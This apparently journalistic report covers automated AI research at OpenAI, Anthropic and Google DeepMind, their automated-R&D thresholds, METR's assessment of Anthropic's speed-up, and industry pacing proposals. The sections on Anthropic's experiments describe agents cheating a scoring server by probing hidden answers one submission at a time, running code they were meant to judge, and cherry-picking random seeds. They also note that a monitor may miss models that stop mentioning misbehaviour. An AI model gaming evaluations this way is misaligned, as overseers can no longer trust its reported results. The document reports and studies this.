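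The statements are consistent if OpenAI is building the means and leaving the final decision for later. But Pachocki's reason for building the means is competition, which will probably be stronger when OpenAI decides. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work that it can't make safe enough, and the July pause shows that it will accept some delay.

OpenAI's plan has also changed since 2023, when Superalignment was supposed to produce an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI now aims for an AI researcher that can work on deep learning in general, and adds that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". How much it would help safety depends on how much of its time OpenAI gives to safety research. If these systems spent 90% of their effort on capabilities, safety research could speed up enormously and still fall further behind capabilities research.

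### Claude on a problem with a score

Anthropic has published experiments that test whether AI can do alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the first large one. The motivation is a shortage of researchers, who have far more promising ideas than time. Anthropic would like Claude to take over well-specified problems so that researchers can spend their time on vaguer ones that need more human judgment.

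The problem in this experiment was weak-to-strong supervision, or how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The teacher stands in for people, and the student stands in for an AI system that outperforms them. The researchers used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The student had to learn to pick the better of two chatbot answers, using the teacher's often mistaken labels. Its result is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

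PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, and all of them shared a forum and a code store. They could send predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, they had reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

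This comparison somewhat overstates Claude's advantage. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they put in about 112 hours between them, and they only tuned existing methods. The agents could also have their predictions scored any number of times, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Still, most companies would readily pay $18,000 for that much improvement on a real safety problem.

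Most of the methods were fairly ordinary. One that scored 0.68 trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them. Another, which scored 0.78, estimated where the teacher tended to be wrong and combined the teacher's labels with the stronger model's guesses. The researchers had expected many of the agents' directions to fail.

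People also made an important contribution by starting each agent in a different, loosely described direction. Without these separate starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents performed worse when given a fixed sequence of research steps, because it made them run full experiments before they had tried a small test.

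### What failed to carry over, and how the agents cheated

The best method also worked on other kinds of task, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding model worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the methods, the one based on the teacher's likely errors, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they extracted the larger model's guesses too crudely, and they tried only one idea. But they also conclude that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with.

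The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In coding, the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, but agents ran the programs instead. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best.

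The cleverest trick was to extract the hidden answers from the scoring server. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one and submitted again. If the score rose, the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure about. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

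Anthropic caught and disqualified the cheating entries it reports. It could do this because its researchers understood the problem well and could test the methods on fresh data. If people rely on AI to research a problem they don't understand themselves, they will be worse at spotting this kind of cheating.

### Can Claude align its successor?

A later experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner came closer to the work of making a model safe. Anthropic had Claude work on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model and tested it on three to five public benchmarks. A monitoring agent read each method before Claude ran it. The researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

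Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Its methods also helped on benchmarks it hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, it closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers.

The difference between these averages overstates Claude's lead. Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The experiment's 28 human participants had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one of its runs on deception. Anthropic treats the result mainly as support for having Claude find promising methods and people refine them.

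Anthropic then tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one, since it might eventually want Claude to align Claude's successors. It had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That solution used just over 2,000 training examples, which made it about 15,000 times as efficient as Anthropic's normal procedure.

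This is the best evidence so far that the bootstrapping in Shah and colleagues' plan could work. But the 65% figure comes from tests, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some dangerous failures are also too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Much of the work refined existing methods. For example, 98% of the methods Claude proposed against sycophancy used a single published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

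A monitor based on Opus 4.8 found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of the attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its misbehaviour in its reasoning. If a later model stopped mentioning it, the measured rate could fall while the real rate rose.

### Research that nobody can score

In both experiments, Claude tried to improve a numerical score, but much of alignment research has no such score. No benchmark can establish whether a model that behaves well in every test would still do so once it could escape human control, or whether a safety case has overlooked a danger. Anthropic says such "fuzzier" problems are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research.

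This could make safety research fall behind capabilities research even if AI helps equally with every measurable task. Suppose 80% of capabilities research has a reliable score but only half of safety research does, and AI makes the scored work a hundred times as fast in both. Capabilities research then goes almost five times as fast overall, but safety research goes only about twice as fast because people still do the other half at the old speed.

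Training may widen the difference. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. Pachocki also thinks OpenAI's ability to check its alignment methods is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves. Checking them depends on predicting how a model will behave in new situations, and OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of this. Researchers would need one to trust more powerful AI, but Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without that AI's help.

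Anthropic hopes that progress on scored problems will help with unscored ones. If Claude found a way for weak teachers to train strong students on almost any task, researchers could use it to train Claude to judge fuzzier work, such as the quality of a research plan. But they could check the method only on tasks with known answers, and would have to trust it on the rest. Claude's second-best method helped in mathematics but did harm in coding, so success on one kind of task is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

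Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing good tests. They also foresee "alien science", in which AI systems produce research that people can't readily follow. So far they have found Claude's ideas much quicker to check than to invent. They suggest training AI systems to keep their research understandable, though that would presumably rule out some good ideas.

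### Two papers that their judges rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Princeton University, tested AI on research without a fixed score. The researchers took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to answer each question and write its own paper. It had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results.

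The study appeared on 10 August 2026. One question was close to alignment research because it concerned the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in tabular data that make a model unreliable. The agents' papers received scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, needing human help only with a bug in the software that ran them. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas also resembled those of the human authors. But they gave up on good ideas after weak tests with small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours.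 It then argued that no approach of this kind could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over, even though both finished with more than half of their budget for model use left. These results suggest that AI may become useful for criticising open-ended research before it can do such research well. However, both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the agents' own reviewer, which never recommended acceptance, would have recognised a good one.

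Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Anthropic's agents, which were trying to raise a score, cheated repeatedly. The difference may be partly luck, but it suggests that the scores that make automated research easy to check also give agents something to exploit.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. To check whether the software was to blame, the team repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. The model found real data that suited the question, but it spent its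 $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same ways.

Both companies have released stronger models since then, and Kirgis and colleagues plan larger tests with newer models. OpenAI's November report gives some reason to expect better results. The pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

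That weakens any claim that current AI can't contribute original ideas to research. The evidence doesn't yet extend to safety, because the researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. Others at OpenAI complained that agents lack research taste and produce work that needs close review. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

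### Goal, tool or fallback

In 2023, OpenAI's goal was to build an AI safety researcher. Safety research is now one intended use of a more general AI researcher, which is the company's top priority. Anthropic uses Claude mainly for well-specified problems and says Claude might one day align its own successors. Google DeepMind treats automated safety research as a tool for today and a fallback if AI progress speeds up.

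Much of the difference between the three companies' plans is in emphasis. All three now use AI to help their researchers, and Google DeepMind's plan also has AI do most of the safety work if development becomes fast enough. OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on AI-assisted evaluation, as does Google DeepMind's 2025 paper. None of the three companies has a proven way to check research that has no numerical measure of success.

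The difference in timing matters more. By aiming directly to build an AI researcher, OpenAI may hasten the acceleration that its researcher is supposed to make safe. Google DeepMind would avoid adding to that pressure if it waited, but it might then have to hand over safety research to AI in a hurry, with less practice at catching the kind of cheating that Anthropic found. It may not be waiting, though. If AI is already helping to improve Gemini, as Koray Kavukcuoglu says, Google is also building much of what an automated safety researcher would need.

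## OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all set thresholds for automated AI research, but they test for different things and promise different responses. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, a month after Google had reported no significant acceleration in its own research.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it has as much impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI defines as fully automated AI research and development. This level covers either an agent that surpasses human research scientists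 or a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

Using 2024 as a fixed baseline is a strength, whereas Google compares progress with an undated "historical rate", which could rise over time. If OpenAI's research sped up by 40% a year, it would pass five times the 2024 pace in the fifth year, even without a dramatic increase in any single year.

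The High level is harder to apply because no OpenAI researcher had such an assistant in 2024, so nobody measured how much one would have helped. The speed test for the Critical level would also give its result late. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation. At that pace, OpenAI would build three more generations of models if it waited three months to be sure the pace would last.

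OpenAI requires stronger security at the High level. At the Critical level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Neither Google nor Anthropic makes such a direct promise. However, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

OpenAI has already acted on incomplete evidence of a Critical capability in another field, cyberattacks. In August 2026, it restricted its Astra models because of preliminary signs that Astra might have reached that level, though work on the models continued.

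### Anthropic's doubling

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this capability only in AI research, partly because it can assess that field more easily than the others. Faster AI research could also very quickly lead to every other danger the policy covers.

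There are two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. One is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. This condition would give a warning about as late as one could come, but it is clearer than Google's automation level, where it is uncertain which costs count and whether a model must be able to replace one team or all of them.

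The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate. It compares the pace with what it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also with the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
2. Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
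3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain would be about 81-fold. If computing power still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

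Because Anthropic's threshold uses the word "expects", the company can declare it met because of models it hasn't finished. A Gemini model, by contrast, reaches Google's acceleration level only after it has sped up research.

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer at this level should make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor the developer's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves, and allow for the possibility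 that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's earlier policy was firmer. Semafor reported that it required the company to stop training above a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model above the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In cases its commitments don't cover, it would "strongly consider" a pause. Clear evidence of a lead will be hard to find, since the three companies release frontier models within weeks of one another.

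| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2026 | April 2025 | July 2026 |
| Test for faster research | AI use has made progress substantially faster | High: as much help as a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: a model generation in a fifth of the time | Observed or expected doubling of progress, with automation plausibly a substantial cause |
| Test for full automation | All the work of any Google team on AI capabilities, at comparable cost | Critical: an agent that surpasses human research scientists | All the company's research scientists and engineers, within five times the cost |
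| Baseline | "Historical" rate, no dates | 2024 | Expected pace and fastest sustained pace, both without significant AI help |
| Number for the speed-up | None | Five (Critical level only) | Two |
| Required response | Safety case and approval; strong security for the weights, or a judgment that existing security is adequate | High: stronger security. Critical: safeguards during development too | Logging, security research, alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports |
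| Internal use | Approval before high-risk internal deployment | Security at the High level; development itself at the Critical level | Published risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| Must development stop? | No, if security is adequate | Yes at the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Only as needed, mainly if Anthropic is clearly in the lead |

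Google has the stricter procedure for internal use because its staff need approval before they start using a model, whereas Anthropic's 30-day period begins when it decides that a model already in use poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic's procedure has the advantage that outsiders can read the analysis.

### One company under three policies

A hypothetical company's index of AI capabilities rose by 12 points a year until the end of 2025 and now rises by 24. The company bought extra chips, which on their own would have raised the pace to 15 points a year. AI assistance accounts for the rest of the increase, making progress 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The company's agents complete half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and a smaller share of longer tasks.

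Under Google's policy, the company is far from the automation level. It may have reached the acceleration level, depending on whether a factor of 1.6 is "substantial". Google's old example was a doubling, which suggests that 1.6 falls slightly short if we count only AI's contribution.

OpenAI's Critical level is also far off. If the company's pace was steady from 2024 to 2025, a model generation that used to take twenty weeks now takes ten, and it would have to take four to reach that level. The High level is much closer. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks a day, each of which would take a person three hours. The agents complete five, which saves fifteen hours. If the researcher needs half an hour to check each of the ten results, the net gain is ten hours, more than a full-time engineering assistant would work in a day. If each check takes an hour, the gain falls to five hours,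 less than the assistant would work. Whether OpenAI has reached the High level could therefore depend on how quickly its staff can recognise bad work.

Anthropic's full-automation test is out of reach, and the result of its acceleration test depends on the baseline. The current pace of 24 points is double the fastest earlier pace. However, the company would expect a pace of 15 points without AI's help, because it would still have the new chips. Double that is 30, so on a strict reading the company hasn't met the threshold. It would meet it if it expected its next models to raise the pace to 30 and the acceleration to continue.

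Reasonable people could therefore conclude that this company has crossed a threshold in all three policies, or in none. Crossing one wouldn't by itself require the company to stop development unless it was under Anthropic's policy and clearly ahead of its competitors.

### What OpenAI's agents are doing

Like the imagined company in this one respect, OpenAI saw its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. It hasn't published a comparable estimate of how much faster its research as a whole has become. Its September report contains evidence about the help individual researchers get, which is the subject of the High level.

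By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using agents to produce more than $600 worth of model output a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is roughly an engineer's salary, though this doesn't show that the agents were as useful as an engineer.

Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. As recently as May, they had run for less time than people worked. OpenAI measured running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full day to the total. Fortune nevertheless described the figure as more than three days of research output per human day.

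The number of experiments per researcher was also higher in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. Fewer researchers asked colleagues for technical help. Several teams reported lower attendance at their troubleshooting office hours for experiments, and one ended them to focus on other improvements. But high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, so people were still choosing what to work on.

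In September OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. It is easier to check whether a repaired program runs than whether a proposed research direction is worthwhile, which may take months. If agents do better on tasks that are easier to check, these success rates overstate their ability across research as a whole.

OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such metrics because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. It says only that agents seem to be speeding up research meaningfully, which is consistent with the High level but far from enough to show that the Critical level has been reached.

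### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let staff of the outside evaluation group METR investigate from within the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

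METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Anthropic's scores on it have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

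That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thought the gap might exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure because it added newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three, which finished training between July and October. These internal models rule out the idea that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The blogger thezvi notes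 that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply increased its computing power at a faster rate. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it called this very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Its actual pace would then be about 1.7 times its pace without AI, close to the imagined company's 1.6.

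Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's productivity. The polls are still consistent with a doubling. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

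The public can check little of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. But he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

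METR seems willing to criticize Anthropic, even though depending on the company for access and free use of its models could tempt it to be gentle. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report hadn't adequately supported its conclusions about automated research, though METR agreed that the risk was very low. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

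### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so "about two" would have been a fairer summary than "less than two".

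METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's automated R&D threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not yet" for that date. By early November, METR's Ajeya Cotra read the new assessment and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold (quoted by thezvi).

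Anthropic then accepted this, with a qualification. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner traced the change through successive versions of its prospectus:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also said it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
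- On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

On 9 November, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a particular model and the other about the company's expected pace. Relying on expectations makes sense because, on METR's central figures, the observed speed-up is somewhat less than double under a strict reading of the policy.

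The word "expects" makes sense here because test scores show the effects of research that is already over. But outsiders can't assess a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

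Under its own policy, Anthropic should now put the planned logging, security research and alignment tests into effect. If it redacts important parts of a risk report on a model above the threshold, it must also show the fuller version to an outside reviewer who can publish criticism. Anthropic doesn't have to slow down unless it is clearly ahead.

### A doubling at Anthropic, nothing clear at Google

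Google's finding of no significant acceleration and METR's finding of a doubling conflict less than they seem to. Google's index rose 30% faster after 1 April 2026 than before, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. METR thought a speed-up as low as 30% was possible at Anthropic. Google and Anthropic could both have sped up by somewhat more than 30%, and each assessment would still be a fair reading of noisy data.

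The dates make a larger difference. METR compared the year after October 2025 with the nineteen months before it, while Google split its data at April 2026. Suppose a company's pace rose by half in October 2025 and by another 30% in April. It would then be working 30% faster than in the months just before April, but 95% faster than before October. If Google's researchers were already getting a lot of help from AI last winter, Google's baseline already includes part of the acceleration.

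METR's baseline may instead make the effect of automation look too large. It begins in March 2024, before companies had released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A company that compares its current pace with this baseline may therefore mistake an effect of reasoning models for an effect of automation. But the change at Anthropic came in October 2025, about a year after reasoning models first appeared, so they can't easily explain all of it.

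The choice of tests matters too. Epoch AI's fourth measure showed no acceleration. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest, and Google's 92 tests may cover a different mix of tasks.

The companies may differ in how much they get from AI. Anthropic's staff have had stronger models to work with, and METR found no sign that faster growth in computing power explained the company's acceleration. But Google attributes Argon's above-trend score to faster growth in its investment in computing power. I expect the difference between the companies is real, but we can't tell from the published numbers how large it is.

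A direct comparison would be fairly easy. METR could apply one index to both companies' models, released and unreleased, and split each company's data at October 2025. Google would have to give outsiders the kind of access that Anthropic did.

### If research sped up sharply

All three companies' leaders say that a company that slowed down alone would achieve little, so most of their proposals depend on others joining in. Earlier in 2026, about 1,337 people working at AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Clark gives the full text in *Import AI 467*. The signatories warn that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated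 AI development.

The signatories ask for the means to slow down, but their statement doesn't specify when anyone should use them. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, along with chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but signing doesn't bind their companies to anything.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September and urged companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was itself developing AI at about twice its old pace. This is awkward for Amodei but consistent with the argument that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. Anthropic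 has also agreed to host outside evaluators as part of its commitment to pacing the frontier, which could help rivals verify that a slowdown was real.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want laboratories to agree on a limit to how far AI may surpass people, and to raise it only as developers demonstrate adequate safeguards. Jakub Pachocki suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

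Perplexity is attractive because companies can calculate it with little compute, and a limit on it would apply before a model had sped up anyone's research. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thinks a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model a much better programmer or researcher without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its research kept accelerating. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

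Google's position is mostly support for collective action. It backed Amodei's call, and Demis Hassabis had already proposed that laboratories coordinate a slowdown if a standards body found major risks. Under Google's own Framework, a sharp acceleration would lead to a safety case but not necessarily a halt in training.

Any agreement would also have to cover how companies use the computing power it frees up. After its restrictions on Astra mostly shifted training to other models, OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should include how best to use computing power that falls under new controls. A limit on only the most capable models might leave chips free to run thousands of agents with capabilities just below the limit, all doing AI research.
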